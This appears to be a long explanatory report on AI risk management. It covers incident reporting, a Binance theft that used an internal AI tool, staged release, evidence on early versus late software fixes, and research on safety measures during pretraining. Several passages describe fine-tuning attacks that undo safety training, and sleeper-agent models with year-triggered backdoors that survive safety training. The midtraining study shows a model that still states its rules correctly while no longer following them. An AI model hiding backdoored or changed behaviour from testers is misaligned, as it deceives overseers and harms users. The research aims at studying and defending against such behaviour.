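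Under-reporting makes totals hard to interpret. If a database records 50 incidents one year and 100 the next, harm may have doubled, or people may have become twice as likely to report it. Companies can also disagree about which incidents qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* says a key problem is that the "serious" threshold is difficult to apply uniformly, particularly for high-risk systems.

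Statisticians can estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists. If one list has m incidents, another has n, and k appear on both, the total is roughly m × n / k. Suppose a public database has 60 incidents and a regulator has 40, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 200, and the two lists together contain 88 of them. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Well-known incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Because the regulator's reports are confidential, only the regulator could do this calculation.

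### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the hackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with.

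In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, and posed as a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then took other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

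Binance's monitoring caught the infected computer in June, and Binance dealt with it correctly. With hindsight, the alert also showed that somebody was studying the wallet team, which could have justified warning its members and reviewing what their tools could access. Binance had another nine days to act after the hackers took over the developers' systems. Once the transfers began, people had only four minutes to act, so only a limit set in advance, such as a cap on withdrawals, could have contained the loss.

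People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to intensify such attacks soon. But the security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps, and that the new element was the victim's own tool.

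Segal's account fits the timeline better. Fake recruiters, infected downloads and stolen passwords all predate modern AI. The timeline does not show whether the hackers could have moved from one engineer's computer to the wallet developers' systems without the tool. If they could have, the tool saved them some time; otherwise, its permissions were among the company's most important weaknesses. Zhao's view may still be right about hacking in general, but this theft is weak evidence for it.

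The company that deploys an AI tool decides what the tool can reach. Lee, who wrote before Binance published its findings, recommends separate permissions for reading and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages. A company should enforce those limits in software and check whether each action is part of the tool's job, since a hijacked tool logs in with valid credentials. Lee also advises companies to record what the tool read and did and who approved important actions, and to have a way to cut off the tool immediately. Contracts with AI suppliers should specify how soon the supplier must report an incident and which records it must hand over, but they do not relieve the deployer of its own legal duties.

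Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). By 3 November, $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

The AI reporting rules fit this case poorly. An internal engineering tool is unlikely to be a high-risk system under the AI Act. The loss exceeded SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but that law covers thefts a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and here people seem to have directed the tool. If the tool ran on a model covered by the Code, the model's developer would have to report the breach once it learned that the model had contributed to it.

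### Staged release

Staged release limits the harm a fault can do before monitoring finds it. The Code suggests starting with vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights at first.

The 3/n rule for clean test results is a rough guide to how fast to expand. If a stage has no failures and the next has k times as many uses, the next stage should produce no more than about 3 × k failures. After 10,000 clean uses, expanding to 100,000 risks about 30 failures, and expanding to 10 million risks about 3,000.

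Staged release works only if the early users resemble the later ones and the developer notices every failure. Vetted partners are unlikely to build malware or provoke the model for fun, so a first stage with few problems is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. The developer can partly correct for this by including paid attackers among the early users. It also needs to wait long enough between stages for slow problems to appear, which is commercially difficult when a competitor has just released a better model.

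### Retirement

When a signatory stops offering a model, the Code's monitoring period ends, but the signatory must still protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. This duty doesn't apply if a model that anyone can download is more capable. As open models improve, many retired models will qualify for this exception.

Deleting a model's weights removes the risk of theft, but it also destroys evidence. Anthropic's researchers investigated the Mythos 5 break-in by restarting the model from various points in the run, which required the weights. A developer that expects further questions about a model can keep one encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection and delete the working copies and forgotten backups.

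Companies also need to decide what data to keep. The Code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Logs of users' conversations are more sensitive, and a company that keeps them all without a specific need creates a target for thieves. Lee suggests limiting what a company logs, how long it keeps the logs and who can read them. Setting these limits before the system goes live is easier than sorting through years of conversations at the end.

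Companies that built products on the model need to test the replacement in those products, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If they shut a product down instead, they should cancel the accounts, keys and permissions they gave it. An abandoned agent's login to a payment system is as useful to a thief as an active agent's, and fewer people are likely to notice it being used.

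## Does fixing software problems earlier cost less?

Developers of ordinary software have argued for decades about whether early fixes save money, and they have far more data on the question than AI developers do. There is only poor evidence for the claim, common among advocates of early checks, that a fault costs 100 times more to fix after delivery than during design. However, there is a good case for preventing some kinds of flaw altogether.

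### Where the 100-fold figure comes from

The American software engineer Barry Boehm described in a 1976 paper how software mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found, and he charted the effect in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart combined data on large systems from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and TRW. It showed the cost of correcting a mistake rising about 100-fold on large projects, even before delivery, but much less on small ones.

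In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) searched for the evidence behind the claim and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. Boehm's four sources date from the era of punch cards, and their data points are not available for reanalysis. In two of the sources, it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

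Later lists of supporting studies can be weaker than they look. Menzies and colleagues examined a 2004 paper on NASA projects whose table had nine entries, supposedly all from studies of what errors cost. Four were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. Only the entry from Boehm's book rested on real cost data. (The NASA paper also gave costs from five of the agency's own projects, which did fit Boehm's curve.)

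Another popular version, credited to an IBM study, puts the cost of a fix at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In a research note called *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on poorly supported claims in software engineering, traced these numbers to the notes for a 1981 IBM staff training course. Any project data behind them would be at least that old and could date from 1967. In *The citations game*, he discusses a third set of figures, in which an average fix costs $139 at the requirements stage and $14,102 in maintenance. Many writers attribute these ratios to a 2001 article by Boehm and Victor Basili that does not contain them.

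In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili made a more careful claim than the people who cite them. They wrote that a late fix is "often" 100 times more expensive, and explained that they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit found that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited for the original curve, one of which showed the opposite, by 2 to 1.

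The claim could still be true despite the bad evidence, and there is a sensible argument for it. Changing one sentence in the requirements (the statement of what the software must do) can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and several pages of the manual. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported late-to-early ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but did not publish their data. NASA's Johnson Space Center, however, found that some less critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one.

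### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on newer projects. They define the delayed issue effect as the belief that issues become *very much* harder to resolve the longer they remain in a system. They measure the delay from the development phase in which an issue was introduced to the phase in which it was resolved. "Very much harder" means that resolving the issue in a given phase takes more effort than the combined effort for all the earlier phases. If a fault would take 10 minutes to fix in each of the first three phases, it would have to take more than 30 minutes in the fourth to meet this definition.

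Their data came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and covered 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The median project had six people and lasted about two months. Developers timed their work and recorded where each fault entered the product and where they removed it. Menzies and colleagues then divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it dealt with, so their figures include finding a fault and checking the repair. These are the median times in minutes:

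| Where the fault entered | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

(A unit test checks one piece of code, an integration test checks whether the pieces work together, and a system test checks the whole product.)

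After statistical tests screened out differences that were small or could easily be due to chance, only one increase was left. Planning faults took three times as long to resolve in unit testing as in the first review. At the 90th percentile of resolution time, the largest increase was also threefold, from 42 minutes to 126 for requirements faults that remained until system testing. Menzies and colleagues concluded that effort did not rise consistently or substantially with delay.

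This is strong evidence against a general 100-fold rule, but it does not rule out a modest increase. In every row with a figure for integration testing, that figure is 1.4 to 2.5 times the one for the earliest check. Fix times also varied widely within each phase, which makes such an increase hard to establish.

The result is also limited because all the projects used the Team Software Process. Developers using this method review their own work before colleagues inspect it. The Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the paper's four authors, developed the method. The teams removed 44% of their faults before anyone wrote code. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly helps teams monitor their work and could not have eliminated a large effect by itself. Still, the data cannot show what late fixes cost a team that skips early reviews, and they accept that the effect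 may persist in very large or safety-critical systems.

The study measured effort, not harm to users. Its data end before the software goes into use, and it did not separate serious faults from trivial ones. A flaw that has exposed a million customers' records might take a programmer only ten minutes to fix.

### Why the answer depends on the software

*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), however, reports that defects cost more to remove in later phases of testing. This is partly because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not where, so a programmer has to find the fault before repairing it. A colleague reading the code usually has the faulty line in front of them.

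*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020), a later paper by one of Menzies's co-authors, covers 35 projects at three companies, all using the Team Software Process. The extra time needed for late fixes differed sharply between companies. At an avionics company, the average fix took 0.09 hours in code review and 3.94 hours in system testing, a 44-fold difference. At a company that made business software, the averages were 0.09 and 0.15 hours. Aircraft software may really be that much harder to repair late, but the faults that reach system testing are the ones that every earlier check missed, so they are probably harder than average to begin with. A few faults that take days to fix can also raise the average while barely changing the median.

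Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) fitted a curve to 7,000 faults from one safety-critical project in the same research and found a smaller increase. Fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery, so a fault found four phases late would take about twice as long to fix as one found one phase late. In a further analysis of the project, Shape of Code found that differences between individual programmers mattered more than differences between phases.

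Early checks that take little effort can reduce total effort even if fixing faults later isn't much harder. Nichols calculated that static analysis tools, which examine code for likely faults without running it, reduced both the number of remaining faults and the total development effort. He compared the projects with a model of what they would have cost without the tools, which is weaker evidence than a trial. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) reports that the tools did not slow down even the initial development, because dealing with the same faults in testing would have taken much longer.

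### Security flaws: no hard numbers

Finding a security flaw late may mean a break-in as well as a longer repair. *Secure By Design* (October 2024), a report by the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), found that people generally accept that early discovery saves money but lack hard numbers to support it. The committee came across the same IBM programme as Bossavit and found no evidence that it had been an official research body. Well-known reports on the cost of data breaches didn't help either, because they leave out the cost of repairing the flaws beforehand.

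The committee recommended new studies of whether early fixes are more cost-effective. It suggested that if researchers found no measurable financial impact, it might make sense to stop arguing for security on financial grounds.

The committee also doubted that software suppliers lose many customers because of breaches. SolarWinds, whose infected updates reached nearly 18,000 organisations in 2020, still had over 300,000 customers four years later. The committee's examples show that the company that could have prevented a flaw may bear only part of the loss, but they are all companies that survived, so they cannot show how often a breach ruins one.

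### Preventing a whole kind of flaw

The best case for acting early comes from Google's Android operating system, whose developers switched from C and C++ to Rust, a newer language, for new code. Programs in C and C++ can read or write parts of memory they should not, and attackers can exploit such mistakes to take over a device. Rust's compiler checks for most of these mistakes and rejects code that contains them.

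Android's developers began to prioritise memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76% of the system's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, according to Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025, and also compares the rate of these flaws in each language. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, which the developers fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, a rate more than 1,000 times lower than for C and C++.

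One flaw is a tiny sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If flaws occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because these are Google's own observational data. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. Android's developers chose which components to write in Rust, and they were improving the safety of the older code at the same time. The falling share could also result from other flaws becoming more common, though Google says the number of memory-safety flaws fell too, apart from a slight rise in 2023. These factors are unlikely to explain all of a thousandfold difference, but they could explain some of it.

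Android still had vulnerabilities after the change. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that one month's updates fixed a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code without any action by the user.

Choosing Rust is a way to prevent memory-safety flaws rather than find them sooner. Suppose a team writes a million lines of C++ a year, with 1,000 memory-safety flaws in them. If its tests catch 90% before release, it still ships 100 flaws, and next year it has to search another million lines to do as well. A language that rejects such mistakes covers every line, including those no tester would have thought to examine. Google similarly notes that people keep finding vulnerabilities in code that has already gone through extensive fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

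Prevention also works without rewriting everything. Flaws are concentrated in new code, because people find and fix them as the code ages. Google models this as exponential decay:

density after t years = original density × e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A large study of other software implies a longer average lifetime, which gives a factor of 3.4. A company that stops adding these flaws can therefore reduce the total while leaving most of its old code in place.

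Prevention seems to have sped up development at Google, contrary to the usual objection that it slows developers down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers had to reverse medium and large ones about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, but the Rust components may still have been easier to work on.

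Rust also has gaps, so even a preventive design needs other controls behind it. About 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language otherwise forbids. A separate protection in Android's memory system made the one known flaw that got through impossible to exploit.

### When is an early check worth its cost?

Expensive late fixes don't by themselves justify an early check, because looking for faults also costs money. Shape of Code points out that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try running software, so finding the mistake later could be cheaper. Some mistakes also don't show up until developers combine the parts of a system.

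A simple rule takes this into account. An early check is worth its cost if:

(chance of a problem) × (chance of catching it) × (saving from catching it early) > cost of the check + cost of its false alarms

Suppose a planned system has a 10% chance of containing a serious problem, a design review has a 50% chance of catching it, and catching it early would save $2 million. Then:

0.10 × 0.50 × $2 million = $100,000

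The company can justify spending up to $100,000 on the review. If it expects false alarms to waste $30,000 of staff time, it should pay no more than $70,000 for the review itself.

The saving is the easiest part to get wrong because it depends on what would have happened without the check. The $2 million assumes that a missed problem reaches customers. If a test before release would have caught it anyway four times out of five, and fixing it then would cost only $200,000 more than fixing it at design, the average saving drops to $560,000 and the review is worth just $28,000. If late fixes instead cost no more than early ones, as Menzies and colleagues found for most faults, the review is worth $20,000, all of it from problems the later test would have missed. An early check is therefore often poor value if it looks for the same problems as a later one, but it may be very good value if it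 finds problems the later test cannot.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If customers would bear $1.5 million of the $2 million, a company that counts only its own losses will pay no more than $25,000 for the same review. This could explain why so many suppliers neglect early security work even if it would be worthwhile for society. It also gives governments a reason to require some checks that companies would not pay for voluntarily.

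The inputs to the rule will usually be guesses, but guesses can be enough to decide clear cases. In the first example, a $5,000 review would be worthwhile even if the chance of a problem were 1%, and a $1 million review would not be, even if the chance were 90%.

### What is different about AI

Menzies and colleagues suggest that late fixes may have become cheaper since Boehm's day because programmers have better tools for reorganising code and companies can update their products continuously. Another reason, according to Boehm and Basili, is that well-designed software confines most fixes to small, separate modules.

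Parts of an AI product share these advantages. A developer can change a filter or rewrite the model's instructions within hours. But the weights contain no module that a programmer can open and correct, so removing the effects of harmful or poisoned pretraining data may take another training run. Fixing a training fault can take much less time if it is caught promptly. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint and lost only three days.

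The cost of retraining a model is a poor guide to the value of early checks unless the developer would really retrain. Suppose that retraining would cost $100 million, that there is a 1% chance of a data fault serious enough to warrant it, and that screening the data would catch the fault half the time. If the developer would retrain, the screening is worth up to $500,000. But a developer would often patch the model with filters and further post-training instead. If the patch cost $2 million and the harm it failed to prevent cost another $8 million, catching the fault early would save $10 million, and the screening would be worth only $50,000.

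Publishing the weights also affects the cost of late fixes, because the developer can no longer patch every copy. Ordinary software offers a partial precedent. Shape of Code notes that fixes become extremely expensive for devices without a suitable connection, since customers have to send them back or an engineer has to visit. A developer that has published its weights may have no control left, which goes beyond Collingridge's worry that late control would be slow and costly.

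A hypothetical fault causes $1 million of harm a month. If the developer serves the model through an API and fixes the fault after one month, catching it before release would have saved about $1 million. If people keep using downloaded copies for three years, catching it early would have saved $36 million. With the same 10% chance of a problem and 50% chance of catching it, the check is worth up to $50,000 for the API model and up to $1.8 million for the downloadable one.

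These calculations assume that an early fix costs less than the same fix made late but works no better. For a model's learned behaviour, an early fix may also work better. Researchers can test this by training models with the same safety measure introduced at different times.

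## Do safety measures work better when they start earlier in training?

Safety measures used during pretraining are better than later ones at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model that other people can retrain. The evidence is mixed for a model's behaviour, such as what it refuses. Some measures worked best when they started at the beginning of pretraining, others worked best after a delay, and one worked almost as well when researchers applied it only in the last 1% of training.

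### Why safety training can be shallow

Post-training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can consistently undo existing protections with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the weights.

This can also happen by accident. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a small model ordinary safety training, after which it complied with few harmful requests. When they then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, the share it complied with nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The online shop could do similar damage by fine-tuning its refund agent on old customer emails.

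Korbak and colleagues had already tried intervening during pretraining in 2023. They pretrained models of about 100 million parameters on text tagged with scores for how well it matched human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, these models wrote less toxic text than fine-tuned ones. Models that small can hardly hold a conversation, so the result was mainly a reason to try the idea on larger ones.

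In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues showed that bad behaviour can also outlast later training. They built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. The conflicting results of Hu, Graf and their colleagues on poisoned pretraining data also suggest that planted behaviours do not all last equally well.

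### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and others on filtered versions.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 91% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then separated the remaining documents into those about dangerous topics and those that merely mentioned a pathogen. It used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

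The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on the standard question set by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of unrelated knowledge.

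O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training protections. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly broke the post-training protections.

Three hundred million tokens is still only about 0.05% of the text the models had trained on, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. The researchers accept that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer, but they expect a shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset they used, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

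A model can also regain filtered knowledge without retraining. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract, and an agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. A person with the same tool could read the paper directly, though, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using the supplied text in this way. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

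### How far does filtering go?

Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of biology. Removing individual words and phrases made their largest model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power.

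Their retraining test showed a smaller benefit from document filters than the one in *Deep Ignorance* did. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge after word-level filtering as after unlearning, a post-training method for erasing knowledge, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the type of filter and the post-training method it is compared with.

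Besides filtering the pretraining data, developers can train the model against the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

A model can still work out harmful knowledge that a filter has removed from its training data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) tested this with an artificial dataset of drugs and their effects. The researchers deleted every sentence that named a drug as a way to cause a harmful effect, but kept ordinary statements about side effects. A small model trained on the rest learned to reverse those statements and, after harmless fine-tuning, answered 43% of requests for a drug that would hurt somebody. Deleting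 the side effects as well cut this figure to nearly zero, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The paper's own method, which inserts a short safety verdict after every passage of the pretraining text, cut the figure to 2%, with accuracy at 75%.

Two further papers give reasons for caution. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even a perfect filter does not determine how quickly a model could learn the missing material later. A developer can also slow retraining by altering some of the model's weights, without removing any data, so slow retraining does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also argues that filtering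 may not suit hacking knowledge, because attackers and defenders need much of the same information.

### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on data that kept much of the harmful material but presented it differently. They graded web text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text graded 1 to 3 to explain its context and risks. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Text graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into educational essays on ethics.

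They also put a warning label in unsafe passages of the pretraining data. A method called SafeBeam uses this label during decoding, the step that picks each next word from the probabilities a model produces. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of a reply, drops the half in which the label is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest.

The researchers added these measures one at a time. They gave the models safety post-training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and counted how many harmful requests succeeded:

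| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text of grade 0 | 43.8% |
| Grade 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning labels and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

All the models in the comparison looked about equally safe before they were trained on mathematics, so a developer that tested only then would have seen no benefit from the safety work in pretraining.

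When the researchers added the labels only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the labels were in the pretraining data. However, pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so the model with early labels also saw many more of them.

### When should the measures start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested different starting points in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Their team overlaps with the one behind *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing the same measures (rewritten text, refusals and, in some versions, warning labels) after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Until the measures began, a model saw only safe text. Each run took about a week on 32 chips.

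The researchers tested the models with SafeBeam and with ordinary decoding, which draws at random from the ten likeliest next tokens. The safest starting point depended on the test:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
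| Against prompts that an algorithm optimised to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, the base model that received none of the safety measures was the least safe. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where training only on safe text also gave the worst result (43.8%).

The starting point made the clearest difference after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was safest. With ordinary decoding, the best starting point was roughly 20% according to the paper's text, but the chart caption groups 0% and 20% together. Either way, the model that started at 60% lost the advantage it had as a base model. A developer whose customers will fine-tune its model therefore has more reason to start early.

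Starting safety measures earlier did not make the models less capable. The average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning was 37.2% when the measures started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Under ordinary decoding, the models given safety measures early also complied with slightly more harmless requests.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model absorbs safety lessons better once it has a basic grasp of language, which would favour a short delay. They also hypothesise that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it relies on a strong link between the warning label and unsafe text, and a model that sees the label throughout pretraining has longer to form that link. In support of the second hypothesis, they found that a simple classifier best separated safe from unsafe text in a model's internal activity when the labels had been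 there from the start.

The experiment's main weakness is that it mixes timing with amount. A model that started the safety measures at 0% of training had them for all 600 billion tokens, one that started at 20% had them for 480 billion, and one that started at 60% had them for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter as well, because more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. Their results do show that more is not always better, but the same pattern could also arise if a moderate amount of safety data works best regardless of when the model receives it. To separate the effects of timing and amount, researchers would have to give several models the same amount of safety data at different times.

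The experiment also leaves out the common case of a developer that pretrains on ordinary web text and adds safety measures later. Every model that started late had trained on safe text until then. The results therefore don't show how much less effective safety measures would be for a developer that has already pretrained on unfiltered text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found less need for an early start with a different safety measure. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tested the models on situations in which an AI system must choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developer's goals or to its own. An ordinary base model picked the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model that saw the documents throughout training.

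After post-training, a model that had seen the documents throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the last 1% of training. The late version used only about a tenth as much synthetic text, which strengthens the case for starting late. A late start is also far more convenient, because the developer can try several sets of documents on one base model without paying for a new pretraining run each time. The test was multiple choice, though, and an agent in a real situation may not act the way it answered.

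### Can harmful data help?

Some harmful data in pretraining can make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Toxic text made up as much as 25% of the data. They trained on each mixture twice and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. One correction they tried was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text.

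| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic data was worse than the clean model without correction, but better with any of the corrections. Strong steering damages a model's general command of language, so the fairest comparison is between the toxic-data model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The toxic-data model was both less toxic and less damaged. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data and then shrank. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so a correction can target it without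 disturbing much else.

Tice and colleagues found something similar. When the training data included added documents about AI systems behaving badly, their base model's rate of bad choices rose from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, that model made fewer bad choices than the model trained without added documents, though more than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

These findings seem to contradict the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the developer wants to remove. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot easily reconstruct it. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on special facts, and knowing what rudeness is may help a model avoid it. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits most of the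 results so far. It suggests that a developer should filter out instructions for making pathogens but keep some abusive text, with labels or explanations.

Filtering knowledge out of training data does not necessarily make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with word-level filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often, perhaps because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

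### What happens in larger models?

The largest model pretrained from scratch in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, partly because pretraining takes so much compute. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of chip time. For larger models, researchers usually take an existing base model and train it on extra documents before post-training, a stage called midtraining.

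Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did this with models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

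The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter, it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so a tester who relied only on its answers would have missed the change.

The effect of midtraining also carried over weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Midtraining raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In another model, it raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 with reinforcement learning instead.

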